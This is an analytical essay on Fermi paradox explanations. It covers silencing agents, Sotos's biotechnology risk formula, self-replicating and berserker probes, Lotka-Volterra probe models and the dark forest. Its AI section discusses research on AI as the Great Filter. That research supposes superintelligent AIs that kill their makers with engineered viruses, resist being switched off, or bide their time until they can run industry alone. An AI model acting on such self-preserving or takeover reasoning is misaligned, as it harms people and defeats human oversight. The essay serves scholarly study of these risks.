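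Self-replicating probes that doubled with each generation would reach that number in 28 generations. A longer deadline would also reduce the number of posts needed, which is inversely proportional to the cube of the deadline. With a deadline of 3,000 years, about 240,000 posts would be enough. An agent that looked for living planets instead of radio signals could have far more warning, because the Earth's air has been rich in oxygen for about 400 million years. It could place a post beside every such planet and wait. An AI built by the civilisation itself would not have to travel to reach it.

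An agent that relies on persuasion would find it harder to act as the filter. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, asked whether each new civilisation could pass its rules to the next before that one could receive radio. In all 30 runs of a simulated galaxy with few civilisations, the chain of transmission broke somewhere, even though the gaps between arrivals were as long as 300 million years. Sometimes the next civilisation was too far away for light to reach it in time. An agent that still exists when later civilisations appear doesn't need the chain, but Forgan considers such a long-lived early civilisation improbable.

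A network of such agents in the Milky Way would explain why nobody from our Galaxy has settled the Earth, but not why nearby galaxies show no signs of engineering or why nobody has come from them. Hanson points out that without faster-than-light travel no first comer could impose its preferences on everyone, and that our Galaxy looks much like its neighbours. So either such agents arise in many galaxies, or something else keeps the other galaxies empty and could probably have kept ours empty too.

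### Concealment

Small posts would be easy to overlook, since nobody has searched even the Solar System closely enough to rule out a dormant probe. A few tonnes of machinery near one star in 250 would not conflict with anything astronomers have observed. Astronomers would also miss the agent's work, at least if it acted on one planet at a time, because no telescope can yet make out the surface of an Earth-like planet around another star.

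An agent that wants a silent sky has to stop powerful transmitters as well as ships, including any that a dissident part of the agent itself might build. A single exception could break the silence, since Hanson cites a calculation that the power of one star could drive an intermittent, very narrow-band signal that people at our stage could detect across the entire universe. An agent that only wants to prevent settlement can let civilisations transmit, but then we might expect to hear some of them. Radio searches so far have been too limited to rule out such transmissions.

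Concealment also differs from the other requirements, because an agent could stop every civilisation in the Galaxy without hiding. It has to be inconspicuous only because we have looked and found nothing, and a theory that adds concealment for no other reason is less plausible as a result.

### Persistence

Stars like the Sun were forming billions of years before the Sun, so an agent that explains the whole silence must have been at work for billions of years. If it had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently in any million years, its chance of lasting five billion years would be about 10⁻²². To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need an average lifetime of about seven billion years.

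Temporary lapses matter less. A thousand civilisations spread over five billion years would arrive five million years apart on average, so a lapse of 100,000 years would usually pass without one arriving. With 300,000 civilisations, about six would get through during the same lapse. How durable and how reliable the agent must be therefore both depend on how many civilisations it has to deal with.

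Machines might outlast any institution we know of, but their purpose may not last as long as they do. Forgan observes that cultural norms change, and that a group may discard treaties it once took seriously as its membership changes or its circumstances get worse. Self-replicating machines might hold to their instructions better if they checked every copy against the original. Still, the agent consists of millions of posts so far apart that signals take years to travel between them, and each must keep to the same policy for longer than animals have existed on Earth.

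### The replacement objection

These requirements are hard to meet together. An agent that can reach every civilisation in the Galaxy has, in effect, already settled the Galaxy. It has machines around millions of stars, with unused matter and energy nearby. If civilisations tend to expand into such resources, as the Fermi paradox assumes, we would expect the agent to expand too, and we would see it if it did. The replacement objection is that such an agent therefore doesn't solve the puzzle, because we would have to explain why we don't see the agent instead of why we don't see other civilisations.

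Hanson found it hard to see why probes that hunt down other life wouldn't also colonise the systems they visited, provided colonisation took few resources, since that would give them more probes and deny resources to their competitors. The selection that favours expanding civilisations could also operate inside the agent. If a few of its posts copy themselves more than they should, they will outnumber the others unless the others suppress them.

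The objection is good but not conclusive, because it assumes that the agent would want to grow or that some part of it would escape control. A system designed to remain small and to destroy deviant copies might avoid both. It is also much easier to believe that one system refrains from expanding than that a thousand civilisations each fail to expand, as they must if there is no agent. The agent's defenders still need to explain why the first power to cover the Galaxy would have had the unusual combination of ambition and self-denial this requires, when most goals seem to be better served by using the resources.

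If each civilisation falls to a different agent, such as its own AI, then all of those agents have to refrain from spreading, not just one, because even one that spread would be visible. Agents that never leave the home planet avoid this objection only if something reliably keeps them there.

### Filters that need no agent

An explanation without any agent avoids the replacement objection altogether, because a plague or a war has nothing left to spread when the victims are gone. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, offers an unusually exact one. Let E be the number of individuals, groups or states that have the means to end a civilisation, and P the probability that any one of them does so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If E and P stay constant, the probability that the civilisation is still there after y years is

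C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years, and the mean lifetime is always less than 1/(EP).

Sotos put E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. He expects biotechnology to raise it enormously, since almost 180,000 people wrote or co-wrote five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and an engineered germ spreads by itself. He also thinks nearly every civilisation will develop this technology, because evolution requires some form of inheritance, inheritance is imperfect, and any intelligent species will want to cure the resulting diseases with methods that could also cause them.

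In his worked case, a million people have the means to destroy their civilisation (E = 10⁶), and each has a one in a billion chance of using it in a given year (P = 10⁻⁹). The yearly risk, EP, is then about 0.001, so half of all civilisations are gone within about 700 years. Although the risk in any one year is small, it accumulates over time, and after 56,000 years only about one civilisation in 10²⁴ is left, a low enough survival rate for the agent to count as the filter.

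The figure of one survivor in 10²⁴ also comes from giving every civilisation the same E and P. Suppose one civilisation in a million is a thousand times safer than the rest, with an EP of 0.000001. About 95 per cent of these safer civilisations would survive 56,000 years, so roughly one in a million of all civilisations would remain. Sotos argues that defences won't save anyone for long, because new attacks keep appearing and each needs its own remedy. That may be true of most civilisations, but the formula's result holds only if it is true of practically all of them.

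Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, favours many different hazards over a single one as the filter. He knows of no single effect nearly always lethal at the same stage on practically every planet. He suggests that the number of species that survive n threats falls as an inverse power of n, just as the number of scientists with n publications does. But an inverse power falls slowly. With the values he quotes for publications, 0.6/n², a species would have to face almost 800 threats before the survivors were down to one in a million. If each threat independently killed half the species that faced it, 20 threats would be enough. The analogy with publishing is also weak support for a law of extinction.

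The greatest difficulty for Sotos's model is dispersal. He says that a civilisation on several planets should count as several civilisations, each with its own E and P, because one attack is unlikely to kill them all. Surviving settlements can then replace those that die. With EP at 0.001, a settlement lasts 1,000 years on average. If each one founds another every 500 years, new settlements appear twice as fast as old ones die, and a standard model of random births and deaths gives the settlements as a group about an even chance of never dying out.

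Sotos replies that biotechnology will come before interstellar colonisation. This is plausible, but it has to come early enough to destroy a civilisation before it spreads. If 300 years pass between dangerous biotechnology and the first self-sustaining settlements out of reach of an epidemic, about 74 per cent of the civilisations in his worked case survive to settle there. To stop all but one in a million within 300 years, EP would have to be about 0.046, which gives a median survival time of only 15 years. Epidemics and wars can act as filters only while everyone lives within their reach. An outside agent must also act before a civilisation spreads too far, but it can pursue those who leave.

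## A civilisation's own AI as the agent that stops it

A civilisation's own AI is the candidate agent that could most easily reach it, because the AI is already on the planet. The problem is that the AI would remain after its makers were gone.

### Garrett's race

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) argues that AI could destroy a civilisation before it settles other planets. He assumes that technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy and that each develops AI early on. AI then improves far faster than spaceflight, because it draws on exponentially growing data and computing power and can in theory improve itself almost without physical constraint. Settlers have to deal with energy, materials and a hostile environment, and nobody has solved the medical problems of living off the Earth or worked out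 how to govern several planets. Garrett cites predictions that machines will surpass human intelligence within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on other planets may take many decades or even centuries. Until then, everyone lives on one planet, where AI could kill them all.

Garrett describes two ways AI could destroy the civilisation that made it. Rival groups may build AI into their weapons before it becomes superintelligent, and its rapid decisions could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that nobody intended. Alternatively, a superintelligent AI may treat its makers as a nuisance because they use energy and space, and release an engineered virus. Only the superintelligent AI counts as an outside agent, since the nuclear war is still ordinary self-destruction.

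In late 2026 the comparison with spaceflight still looks right. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that by June SpaceX had presented a satellite for AI computing and was planning a constellation of up to a million. But these are commercial ambitions, and nothing in space can yet repair or copy itself without supplies from Earth. Ivliev, who drafted the paper with help from two commercial AI systems, guesses that industry able to do this is 50 to 200 years away.

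The race matters to Garrett because he thinks settlement would protect a civilisation. If AI destroyed the people on one planet, those on another could survive and learn from the mistake, and remote outposts could serve as isolated laboratories for dangerous systems. Settlement might protect against a nuclear war, and perhaps a virus, but it would hardly protect against a superintelligence that set out to kill the settlers too, since machines are, as Garrett points out, better suited to space than people are. Settling Mars a few decades before superintelligence arrives may therefore make little difference. AI could then destroy even a civilisation that had settled a second planet, which is more than Garrett's argument requires, but an AI able to do that could also spread into space itself.

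### One new civilisation a century

Garrett uses the Drake equation to work out what we should expect to detect if almost every civilisation collapses in this way. He puts L, the lifetime of a civilisation that communicates by radio, at 100 to 200 years. He takes the product of the three astronomical terms to be about 0.1 a year, which he regards as fairly well established. For the product of the terms for life, intelligence and technology he uses another 0.1, which he calls highly optimistic. This gives

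N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

so only one or two civilisations are using radio in the Galaxy at any one time. Large radio telescopes see a small patch of sky at once and would probably miss them.

At the same rate of 0.01 a year, one new civilisation appears every century, or about 50 million over the past five billion years. AI must have stopped all of them from settling the Galaxy, a consequence that Garrett doesn't mention. If their fates were independent, AI had at least an even chance of stopping them all only if each one's chance of escaping was below about one in 70 million. Garrett claims only that almost all technical civilisations collapse. If "almost all" meant 99.9 per cent, 50,000 would have escaped.

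Lower values for the biological terms would ease this demand, but they would also remove the evidence for a short L. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower for the last three terms. If their product is one in ten million instead of one in ten, N is 10⁻⁸ L, and civilisations could last a million years each and there would still usually be none for us to hear. We can therefore infer very little from the silence about how long civilisations last. A short L also requires the AI to stop transmitting when its makers die, since radio telescopes can't distinguish a civilisation from the machines that replaced it.

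### Bailey's second species

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, arrives at AI by ruling out other threats. He teaches at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, and wanted his colleagues to take long-term risks from technology more seriously. He cites a 2019 estimate that the chance of all natural causes together wiping out humanity in a given year is less than one in 14,000, and probably less than one in 87,000. At one in 87,000 a year, the risk over 200 years is about 0.2 per cent, which is too low for natural disasters to stop practically every civilisation in the time that Garrett allows. Bailey thinks climate change is slow enough for people to respond to it, and that nuclear weapons are hard to make and the countries that have them are afraid to use them. He thinks AI is more dangerous because it spreads more easily and nobody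 fully understands how it works.

This elimination is incomplete. Humanity has survived its nuclear weapons so far, but that is weak evidence about whether other species, with other politics, would survive theirs. Bailey also dismisses the idea that life rarely begins, arguing that we should assume the Earth is typical. But anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where life began, however rare such planets are, so the Earth can't be a random sample.

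Bailey's positive argument is better. He treats an advanced AI as a second intelligent species on the same planet and compares our position to that of the Neanderthals, who died out after modern humans arrived. He uses two claims by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to argue that a machine is likely to come into conflict with its makers whatever its final goal, even if it hasn't inherited our appetite for conquest. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a clever machine won't necessarily share its makers' values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost anything.

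If this is right, it applies to the AI of any species, whatever its biology, which is the kind of shared cause a filter needs. But an AI that acquires resources because they help with almost anything has no obvious reason to stop at its home planet. Bailey accepts this and suggests that the filter may be a competitive AI that left its home world and now moves through the cosmos killing biological rivals. This differs from his original theory because one travelling AI would stop every civilisation, instead of each being stopped by its own.

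### Why an AI doesn't explain an empty sky

The replacement objection is especially strong when the agent is an AI, because the usual reasons for thinking a superintelligence dangerous are also reasons for thinking it would expand. Hanson made this point in a blog post about future disasters: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." His remark prompted a longer forum essay, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, in which UFAI stands for unfriendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals are bad for its makers. The essay counts such an AI as expanding, lasting life, so a civilisation that loses control of one has still, in a sense, got through the Great Filter.

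Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk and anthropic reasoning, had argued along these lines in 2010, in *sia says ai is no big threat*. Suppose that an AI escapes human control in the next century and goes on to remake the reachable universe to suit its goals. Our star would then have passed the whole filter. Nobody else in roughly our past light cone can have been in the position we are in now, or they would probably have produced an AI of their own and our part of the universe would show it. So if such an AI lies in our future, the entire filter lies behind us. (The title refers to a further step, which uses the self-indication assumption to argue that the filter is probably ahead of us.)

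The forum essay concludes that belief in a late filter is in tension with belief in AI as the main threat to humanity. The more confident someone is that most civilisations at our stage fail to expand, the less they should expect ours to end by producing an AI that expands. But this doesn't show that AI is safe. The essay imagines a universe in which a planet has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of surviving its own AI. In that universe AI destroys nine civilisations in ten, but space is silent because intelligent life almost never arises. A commenter wrote that people at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, had always believed that AI makes the Great Filter more puzzling.

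Another forum post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, is optimistic partly because it assumes that humanity isn't special among the stars. If millions of other civilisations have been through this stage without producing an AI that remade the Galaxy, perhaps we won't produce one either. This argument only works if there were others, and Sandberg and colleagues gave about even odds that we are alone in the Galaxy. It would also offer little comfort if the others had all died of something else. The title of a 2014 post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, gives two alternatives. Either few civilisations ever reach the point of building such an AI, or building one is much harder than it looks.

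### How much warning we would get

Hanson's remark assumes that we would see an expanding AI before it reached us. Suppose one sets out from a distance D and spreads at speed v. Light from its first activities arrives after D/c years, where c is the speed of light, and the AI itself arrives after D/v. The warning time is the difference,

D(1/v − 1/c).

With D in light years and v as a fraction of light speed, the warning in years is:

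| Speed of expansion | From the far side of the Galaxy (100,000 light years) | From 1 million light years | From 100 million light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 c | 900,000 | 9 million | 900 million |
| 0.5 c | 100,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 0.9 c | 11,000 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 0.99 c | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.999 c | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

These figures also assume that the AI does something conspicuous from the start, such as dimming its star, and that somebody is looking.

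An AI spreading at moderate speed would give ample warning of its approach. At 0.999 of light speed, it would cross the Galaxy only a century behind its own light, and a commenter on the forum essay thought this solved the Fermi paradox. He expected civilisations to develop superintelligence less than 200 years after their first detectable signals, so hardly any would have time to notice the AI coming. In his view, every civilisation young enough to wonder about aliens would see an empty sky, even if AIs had already consumed the other side of the Galaxy.

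Others in the discussion doubted that anything could travel so fast and arrive intact. A probe at 0.999 c carries about 4,000 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as one at a tenth of light speed. Its collisions with interstellar dust would be correspondingly more violent, and it would have to shed all that energy to stop. The proposer replied that accelerators already push particles much closer to light speed than this, but doing the same to a machine and then stopping it at its destination is much harder.

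Even if such speeds are possible, they don't remove the puzzle. Suppose one AI arose in the Galaxy, 100,000 light years from us, at some time in the past five billion years, with every date equally likely. We could be unaware of it only if it began within the last 100,000 years, because otherwise its light would have reached us. The chance of that is one in 50,000, however fast the AI travels. If it had begun earlier, we would see it approaching, or it would have arrived before humans existed.

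The commenter is right that we can look at the sky only if the AI hasn't arrived, and this changes the calculation. The AI takes D/v years to arrive and can't be seen for the first D/c of them, a fraction v/c of the total. At 0.99 c, people would see an empty sky for 99 per cent of the time before it reached them. Fast expansion therefore explains why survivors see nothing, but not why there are any survivors at this date. Another commenter replied that if intelligent life were common and its AIs this fast, the overwhelming majority of civilisations with empty skies would exist much earlier in cosmic time than ours, since later planets would already be taken. How much that should count depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Hanson's claim should be corrected slightly to say that an expanding AI would probably be either visible or here.

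### An AI that dies with its makers

The replacement objection doesn't apply if the AI fails to outlive the civilisation it destroys. Garrett's argument seems to depend on this, because he accepts that a post-biological civilisation could spread throughout the Galaxy, and he takes the lack of any sign of civilisations spanning star systems or galaxies to mean that they are extremely rare or don't exist. In his conclusion, he mentions calamities that end both the biological and artificial civilisations. A nuclear war could do this by wrecking the power stations and factories the machines depend on. He gives no comparable reason why a superintelligence would perish after releasing its virus, and he even finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need biological support.

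There may be a period in which an AI can kill its makers but can't yet run mines, power stations and chip factories without them. An AI capable of long-term planning would have good reason to wait until it could run them alone, the same reason Bailey gives for expecting it to protect itself. A reckless AI, or one with a goal it could achieve within a week, might not wait. Some civilisations could well end this way, but it is much harder to believe that practically all of them do, since a single slightly more patient AI would have a planet to itself and be free to expand.

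An AI that has broken down also can't stop later species on the same planet. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson argues that a disaster which leaves plenty of life behind is a delay rather than a filter. He estimates that the Earth can support life for another 1.5 billion years. Complex cells and sex would survive even the loss of most animals and plants, and he thinks that something as advanced as humans would probably evolve again. Sade and colleagues expected another lineage to catch up within about 100 million years if gamma rays had ended ours. At that pace the Earth could produce up to fifteen more technological species. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance of escaping its own AI, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 1.5 per cent. An AI that kills its makers and then breaks down must therefore be about fifteen times as reliable as one that stays to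 prevent a successor, unless it sterilises the planet first.

Hanson assumes here that no very hard step lies between simple animals and humans. If one does, a planet might never produce another technological species after a single extinction. But few planets would then have produced even one, so there would be less need for AI as an explanation of why civilisations haven't spread into space.

### An AI with no wish to expand

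An AI might survive and stay where it is. One commenter on the forum essay gave the example of wireheading, in which a machine satisfies its goal by taking control of its own reward signal instead of acting in the world. Such a machine might need little more than a power supply. It would presumably guard that supply and have some reason to build defences and spares, but a star provides enough energy to build and run many of them.

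Sergey Popov argued in a 2026 article, which Ivliev summarises, that as civilisations become too complex to run themselves, they will hand more and more of their large decisions to AI. If the main motives for settling the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI will drop the project. Popov's AI restrains its civilisation instead of killing it, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI on its own.

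Ivliev agrees about prestige but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that many goals favour keeping a backup somewhere else. He puts this as a condition,

pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe in one place destroys a civilisation without backups, V is the value it sets on its own survival and on its knowledge, and c is the cost of sending small probes with archives and repair equipment, as a share of its energy budget. (This c has nothing to do with the speed of light.) Since c is tiny for an advanced civilisation, he says, a cautious one needs only a nonzero p and a finite V to send some.

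Ivliev's argument is too quick, because a nonzero p can still be too small to justify a backup, and the formula counts only the cost of building and launching one. A copy that is light years away and able to develop on its own could also become a rival. Hanson suggests in *Two Types of Future Filters* that a government confined to one star system might forbid interstellar colonies, for fear that they would escape its control and eventually become more powerful. An AI could have the same fear of its own copies. If r is the expected harm from copies that turn into rivals, the condition becomes pV > c + r, and r needn't be small. So an AI could rationally stay at home, and Ivliev's argument doesn't rule out that many do.

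Another forum post, *What would an ultra-intelligent machine make of the great filter?*, gives a stranger reason for caution. It imagines a new superintelligence that sees no aliens, yet calculates that many other stars should have produced spacefaring civilisations and that it could send out self-replicating probes with very little effort. The post speculates that the machine would settle on the zoo hypothesis, the idea that advanced aliens are present but leave younger worlds alone. It might then decide not to expand, to avoid annoying them. If every AI reasoned this way, a mistaken belief in aliens could keep the Galaxy empty. But a machine that took the biological uncertainties seriously would also consider that it might be alone, and some machines would surely take the risk of expanding.

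All of these motives have the same weakness, which is that some AIs might not share them. Bailey uses the orthogonality thesis to show that an AI needn't be friendly, but the thesis equally implies that AIs needn't have the same goals as one another. With Garrett's 50 million civilisations, if one AI in a million had goals that called for expansion, about fifty would have expanded, even if all the others were content not to. Ruling this out would take a general law about artificial minds, for instance that any sufficiently capable one ends up tampering with its own reward. Nobody has shown that there is such a law, and the theory usually cited for the danger of AI predicts the opposite.

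### An AI that expands quietly

Ivliev thinks an expanding power would more likely work through small machines that hibernate, communicate rarely and take only what they need, whereas most arguments about visibility assume it will consume whole stars. His example, a ten-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light, has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of collector near the Earth in nine hours. At a tenth of light speed it would need a hundred times as much, which is still about two million times less than Drake's figure of 10²² joules for a craft able to mine and build at its destination, though ten kilograms of machinery might not be able to do the same job.

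There are about 10,000 stars within 100 light years, so one launch a year would send a probe to each of them in 10,000 years. If each successful probe then made two or three more from local material, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. Ivliev expects the senders to limit this growth by auditing the probes and keeping the power to shut any of them down. No telescope could detect such a network at interstellar distances. Searches have found no galaxies whose starlight a civilisation has mostly captured, but that has no bearing on whether ten-kilogram probes exist.

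An AI that killed its makers and then spread like this would escape the replacement objection, but Ivliev doesn't use the idea for that purpose. Like Tipler, he argues that probes should have reached the Solar System long ago, and nobody has found one. They might be too sparse or too small to notice, or every civilisation might have scruples about sending them. He prefers the explanation that no old civilisation near enough to reach us ever ran self-extending industry in space, because this doesn't require perfect secrecy or restraint from everyone. He places the filter before that point, and the difficulty of controlling AI is one of several things it might consist of.

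He probably makes too much of the missing artefacts, since nobody has searched the Solar System closely enough to rule out small dormant probes. But it is hard to accept that every AI would be quiet. Garrett's superintelligence kills its makers because they take up energy and space, and it would be odd for a machine with that motive to leave the rest of the galaxy unused. An AI that killed only to avoid being switched off would be more likely to stay quiet. But a machine so intent on surviving would want to know what else was evolving nearby, and might interfere.

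### Machines that stop when nobody needs them

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that falling birth rates are the filter, and that a civilisation's machines stop when their makers die out. Dougan expects the average number of children per woman worldwide, which was 2.2 in 2023, to settle at about 1.35, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. At that rate, his model projects about ten million people in 2549 and ten thousand in 3002. At a long-term rate of 0.6, it projects ten thousand in 2434. He thinks any intelligent species with medicine, contraception and a comfortable life would die out the same way.

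Dougan recognises that machines could carry on without their makers and asks why we don't see them colonising the Galaxy. He answers that machines never become conscious. They remain tools, and they stop operating when their last user dies because they are no longer needed. He believes this because otherwise we would see them, so his evidence for the claim is the same absence of machines that the claim is meant to explain. Someone who thinks the Galaxy never had other civilisations can accept the same observation without concluding anything about machines.

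Expansion also doesn't require consciousness. A self-replicating probe needs instructions and spare parts, and it could follow the instructions for as long as it worked, even if nobody was left to benefit. A population that knew it was dying out might be especially keen to send archives or frozen embryos to other stars, and its tools would carry out the task. There would be time for this, since in Dougan's main forecast a billion people are still alive in 2300, which is later than Ivliev's longest estimate for self-extending industry in space.

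The demographic part is no more likely to hold everywhere. Dougan's model uses one average for the whole species, so it can't represent groups that keep having large families. If a community of one million grew by 1 per cent a year from now on and its children kept its customs, it would number about 800 million in 2700, when his model has one million people left on Earth. Customs may well not last that long, but this filter requires every such group on every planet to give up large families before anyone launches a self-sufficient probe.

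### When evidence for one danger counts against the other

If AI would be visible and other late filters wouldn't, evidence about one danger is also evidence about the other. James Miller of Smith College explored this with a set of Bayesian models in *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018). Its premise is that humanity can be at serious risk from the Great Filter or from an unfriendly AI, but not from both.

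Evidence for a late filter lowers the probability of an AI takeover, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20 per cent probability that a late filter other than AI will stop us, a 20 per cent probability that an AI will take over and expand, and a 60 per cent probability that neither will happen. Somebody then finds independently evolved life on Mars, a discovery that is ten times as likely if the late filter is ahead of us as in either of the other cases. Multiplying the late filter's share by ten gives weights of 200, 20 and 60. Divided by their total of 280, these become 71 per cent for the late filter, 7 per cent for the AI and 21 per cent for neither. The probability of an AI takeover has fallen by almost two thirds, although we have learned nothing new about AI itself. Similarly, a discovery that made an AI takeover more likely would reduce the probability of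 a late filter.

Miller's more surprising conclusion is that convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly make us more optimistic than evidence for only one. This can happen if two warnings together cast doubt on the method that produced them. Suppose, with the same starting probabilities, that an assessment method has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, in which case it flags any real danger and raises no false alarms. Otherwise it is worthless and flags each danger on the toss of a coin. If it flags only the late filter, the chance that one of the two dangers is real rises from 40 to about 93 per cent. If it flags both, it can't be sound, because at most one danger can be real, so its warnings are worthless and the chance is still 40 per cent. This result depends on being sure beforehand that the two dangers can't both be real.

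That certainty depends on AIs being unable to hide. Suppose there is some probability q that AIs which take over always die or stay out of sight, for a reason common to all of them. An AI could then be the late filter, and life on Mars would be evidence for that possibility. In the Mars example, if q is 10 per cent, the discovery lowers the probability of an AI takeover from 20 to 13 per cent. If q is 50 per cent, the discovery raises that probability to 30 per cent, and if q is 25 per cent, it leaves it unchanged.

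## Attack by an older civilisation or its machines

An attacker that travels between stars needs to arise only once to stop all the others, whereas an AI that stays at home can stop only its own makers, so every civilisation would have to build one. The attacker could be a fleet of machines sent to hunt down new civilisations, a frightened civilisation that shoots at any other it detects, or settlers who take over the Galaxy and destroy the rest without meaning to. The Earth has had life for billions of years and nothing from another star seems to have touched it, which is a difficulty for all three ideas.

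### Deadly probes

The idea that self-replicating machines kill young civilisations is called the berserker hypothesis, after Fred Saberhagen's *Berserker* stories, which began to appear in 1963. David Brin discussed it as "deadly probes" in a 1983 survey of explanations for the silence. In *Xenology*, a popular essay on the same subject, he describes two ways it could start. A civilisation might release such machines by accident. Or, in a variant he credits to the writer Gregory Benford, a paranoid species might build them on purpose because it wants no competitors. Its probes would copy themselves until they filled the Galaxy, then listen for radio traffic from new technological species and fly to the source with powerful bombs.

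A single launch of deadly probes would keep the sky silent even if civilisations were common and travel between stars were easy, because the probes would kill every civilisation shortly after it discovered radio. Brin wrote at the end of his 1983 paper, in a passage reprinted by Science Frontiers, that only deadly probes and "ecological holocaust" seemed wholly consistent with both observation and the principle that aliens won't all behave alike.

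Unsigned lecture notes on Brin's paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, assume that one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic. If the Galaxy has had 100,000 technological species, at least one would almost certainly have launched an attack. If it has had 1,000, the chance is about 10 per cent. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible if there have been many technological species, which is also when the silence most needs explaining.

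Probes might also explain why neighbouring galaxies look empty, which a police force confined to the Milky Way could not. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model of self-replicating probes that cross from one galaxy to another. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half of the visible universe by now if one star in 100 quintillion had launched them at a thousand times that rate, or one in 100 quadrillion (10¹⁷). At close to the speed of light, one star in 100 quintillion (10²⁰) would be enough, or about one launch per billion galaxies. If probes built to destroy can travel as well as probes built to explore, one species could silence a very large region.

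Hanson's objection is again that such probes would gain by colonising the systems they visit. He considered whether fear of retaliation might hold them back, but asked what they would have to lose if they could hide where they came from. The objection is strong against a species that wants as much territory as possible, but weaker against Benford's paranoid species, which would see a colony with its own industry, light years from home, as a competitor to fear. Such a species might well prefer a thin network of probes with orders not to multiply any further. Those orders would have to last through every replacement of the probes, which means 5,000 generations of copies over five billion years if each probe works for a million years.

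### Probes that prey on other probes

Copying errors could change what the probes do. One proposed solution to the Fermi paradox is that some self-replicating probes mutate into predators that take other probes apart for materials, which keeps the number of probes too low for us to notice. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan 2019) tested this idea. Its predators hunt other probes, not civilisations, but the model and its successors help show whether a fleet of deadly probes would stay hidden and keep to its task.

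Forgan placed 500 stars in a ring between 7 and 10 kiloparsecs from the centre of the Galaxy and joined them with the shortest network of routes that connects them all. At each star he used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists apply to foxes and rabbits. With R for the number of ordinary probes and P for the number of predators, both in thousands, and leaving out the traffic between stars, they are

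dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = gRP − mP

Here b is the growth rate of the ordinary probes, and K is the number of them that a star system's resources can support. Predators destroy ordinary probes at rate a, multiply by doing so at rate g, and die at rate m. Time is in millions of years. In the main run, b is 0.6, K is 20, a is 1.33, and g and m are both 1. The run starts with 1,800 ordinary probes and 1,000 predators at one star.

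The two populations spread along the network and oscillate with a period of about nine million years, but the oscillations die away. At equilibrium, R = m/g, which gives 1,000 ordinary probes per star, compared with 20,000 without predators. About 430 predators live alongside them. With much less traffic between stars, the Galaxy took 200 to 400 million years to settle. When Forgan let growth rates, resources or traffic vary from star to star, the totals kept oscillating, but large numbers of ordinary probes survived. He concluded that predators don't solve the paradox.

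That conclusion seems too firm, because these runs don't vary how well the predators hunt. If a and g are both a thousand times larger, the same formulas give one ordinary probe and about half a predator per star. Such equations are unreliable at numbers that small, because they allow fractions of a predator, but populations that small would make probes hard to find.

A better reason to doubt that predators would clear the Galaxy comes from *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), which points out that the original probes spread outwards at top speed in every direction. A predator that appears by mutation behind the front starts late and, like the original probes, has to stop to copy itself, so its descendants never catch up with the leading probes while there is still empty space ahead.

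Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, corrected a different assumption. Forgan's predators starve if they run out of prey, as foxes do. But a mutated probe would probably still be able to mine asteroids. With x for the original probes and y for the mutants, their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The new term Ay is the mutants' growth from raw materials, and B is the small rate at which originals turn into mutants. If A is greater than the mutants' death rate γ, the mutants multiply even without prey. Once y passes (α − B)/β, the originals decline, and because y keeps growing, they die out. The mutants then spread about as fast as the originals would have without mutation, so there are just as many probes to see.

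The populations return to cycles, or settle at a fixed level, if mutants can feed only on other probes. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against adding a code that stops a probe from foraging once it no longer recognises its own kind. Linking recognition to foraging makes it more likely that a single error damages both and produces a predator that lives only on the originals.

For deadly probes, the dangerous mutation is one that removes the limit on copying. If such a mutant also used probes that still had the limit as raw material, it would replace them, and the fleet would turn into a swarm of colonisers. However, the equations assume that mutants win when the two kinds meet. A fleet built to destroy things would vastly outnumber its first mutant and might destroy it.

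### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), the universe is full of civilisations that hide and kill, like armed hunters in a forest at night. Liu derives this from two axioms. The first is that survival is every civilisation's first need. The second is that civilisations keep growing and expanding while the total matter in the universe stays the same. Lane gives both axioms some support in *Self-Preservation and Information*, which applies the instrumental convergence thesis to extraterrestrial civilisations and expects all of them to seek survival and resources.

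The axioms alone don't give a civilisation a reason to attack, so Liu adds a chain of suspicion and a technological explosion. The chain of suspicion begins when civilisation A detects civilisation B and doesn't know whether B is peaceful. Even if B is peaceful, A doesn't know whether B believes that A is peaceful, or what B thinks A believes about B, and so on. Conversation might help, but either side can lie, and at a distance of 100 light years a question and its answer take 200 years.

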